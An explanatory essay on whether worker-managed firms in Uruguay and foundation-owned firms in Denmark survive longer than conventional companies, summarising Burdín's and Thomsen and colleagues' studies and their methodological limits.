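Few businesses exist mainly to benefit strangers, but some have owners who are supposed to serve a group. In a worker-managed firm, the members elect those who supervise the managers and usually have one vote each. Economists had several reasons to expect such firms to fail, which Burdín (2013) reviews in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*

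In 1958, Benjamin Ward assumed that the members of a worker-managed firm would maximise income per worker instead of total profit. Suppose n workers produce 10√n units, each selling for £1,000, and the firm pays £20,000 in rent. Income per worker is highest with sixteen members, who get £1,250 each. If the price doubles, sixteen members would get £3,750 each, but four would get £5,000. The members who expected to stay would therefore want the other twelve to leave, whereas an ordinary firm would respond to the higher price by hiring. Researchers haven't observed this in practice, perhaps because people who are equally likely to be dismissed won't vote for dismissals. Maximising average income is also an odd way to show concern for the group, since it ignores anyone who leaves.

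Another worry is that members will invest too little. Suppose a machine costs £100,000 and brings in £30,000 a year for five years. A member who will retire in three years, and who has no shares to sell, benefits from only £90,000 of the return and votes against it. Worker-managed firms may also find it hard to borrow, and they may lose their most skilled members if they pay everyone similar wages. But colleagues who share the profits have a reason to monitor one another, so the firm can spend less on supervisors.

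Burdín used social security records to follow firms founded in Uruguay between February 1997 and July 2009. His sample included 29,125 firms, of which 223 were worker-managed. He counted a cooperative as worker-managed if it had no more than one hired employee for every five members when it started. By the end of the period, 40 per cent of the worker-managed firms had closed, compared with 53 per cent of the conventional ones.

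Because the firms started at different times and differed in other ways, Burdín compared their hazard of dissolution, the chance that an open firm will close in the next short interval. All the estimates below adjust for a firm's initial size, initial wages and founding year, and the first three also adjust for industry.

| Firms compared | Hazard for worker-managed firms |
|---|---|
| All firms | 25% lower |
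| Firms that started with at least six workers | About 40% lower |
| The same, also adjusting for payroll tax | 29% lower |
| Services only, all sizes | 46% lower |
| Manufacturing only, all sizes | No significant difference |
| Transport only, all sizes | No significant difference |

The second row is included because Uruguayan law requires a cooperative to have at least six members, while 84 per cent of conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and small firms tend to close sooner. The third is included because worker-managed firms pay no employer's payroll tax on their members' wages. Burdín thinks the advantage appears in services because service firms need less physical capital, so difficulty raising money matters less.

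Steadier staff numbers explain the survival of Uruguay's worker-managed firms better than workers' refusal to close a failing firm and lose their jobs. Differences in how much employment fluctuated accounted for about a third of the gap in survival between worker-managed and other firms. Worker-managed firms also vary their pay more, but this doesn't explain the gap, because firms with more variable pay tended to close sooner. If workers were keeping failing firms open to save their jobs, the advantage should have been greatest during the economic crisis, when other jobs were scarce. But the hazard of closure was about 35 per cent lower for worker-managed firms in the crisis years of 1999 to 2002 and about 40 per cent lower in the boom of 2004 to 2007, although the estimate for the crisis is imprecise.

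The study's main weakness is that workers and industries were not randomly assigned to one kind of firm. People who join a cooperative may be unusually motivated, and cooperatives may start up where they are most likely to succeed. Burdín acknowledges both problems, and he had no data on productivity. The journal version, *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?* (Burdín, 2014), comes to the same conclusion about survival. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a wider review, also reports that worker cooperatives survive at least as long as other businesses. It finds that they retain a larger share of their profits too, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that members won't invest.

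Surviving longer is only part of competitiveness. Among firms that started with at least six workers and stayed open, employment grew by about 5 per cent a year in conventional firms and 2 per cent in worker-managed ones. In a 2009 survey, Uruguay's worker-managed firms also invested less and produced less value per worker. Worker-managed firms were less than 1 per cent of the firms in Burdín's data. Since they aren't especially likely to fail, he suggests looking for obstacles to starting and expanding them.

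It is also unclear how unselfish the members are. *Worker takeovers* (Dean, 2024) compares employee buyouts with other worker-managed firms in Uruguay. Dean takes it as obvious that workers who buy out a failed company want, among other things, to keep their jobs. A member who votes to cut everyone's pay instead of dismissing three people may care about those three, or she may be afraid of being one of them. Burdín's results are evidence that a firm can survive when its workers control it, whatever their mix of motives.

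### Companies that foundations own

Bosch and Rolex belong to industrial foundations, independent non-profits that usually exist mainly to preserve a company. The founder gives up ownership irrevocably, and afterwards nobody can demand dividends for personal gain. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied 394 foundation-owned firms in Denmark, where this arrangement is common, using data from 2003 to 2012.

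They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond the age of 40, compared with 10 per cent for other firms. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders typically donate a company when it is already mature, perhaps thirty years old. Suppose 100 identical firms start up, 50 close within thirty years, and the founders of ten survivors then donate them to foundations. All ten foundation-owned firms will have survived their first thirty years, compared with 40 of the other 90, although the foundations did not own them during those years.

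Thomsen and colleagues recognise this problem and look separately at firms that had reached the age of 30. In this group, 80 per cent of the ordinary firms had gone by the age of 60, but only 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is fairer but doesn't remove the problem, because a company donated to a foundation when it was 45 years old had to survive until then. Founders may also choose a foundation because their company is already stable and has little debt.

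Estimates from a separate analysis, adjusted for size, profitability and industry, imply that foundation-owned firms had about 36 per cent lower odds than other firms of closing or disappearing in a merger. Among large firms, the odds were about 58 per cent lower. Foundation-owned firms' equity was also 11 percentage points higher as a share of assets, which helps a firm survive a bad year. Their managers were generally less likely to leave than managers elsewhere, but departures rose more sharply after the firm made a loss than they did in family firms, so their boards weren't necessarily soft on managers.

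This is limited evidence about benevolence. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations for which business was secondary to charity, so the most generous owners aren't in the sample. They also didn't test whether a longer outlook improved financial performance. A foundation that refuses to sell shares to outsiders may keep its company in business for a century while rivals raise more money and outgrow it. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues added that nine industrial foundations had helped fund the research.

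The comparison with family firms suggests that patience may matter more than unselfishness. Foundation-owned firms were not significantly less likely to be lost than family firms, whose owners can keep the profits but often want to leave a business to their children. The comparison is rough because Thomsen and colleagues counted a firm as a family firm if a family owned as little as 5 per cent of it. But the result fits Blume and Easley's theorem about investors, since a family that reinvests for its grandchildren and a foundation that reinvests because its charter requires it both take little out of the company each year.
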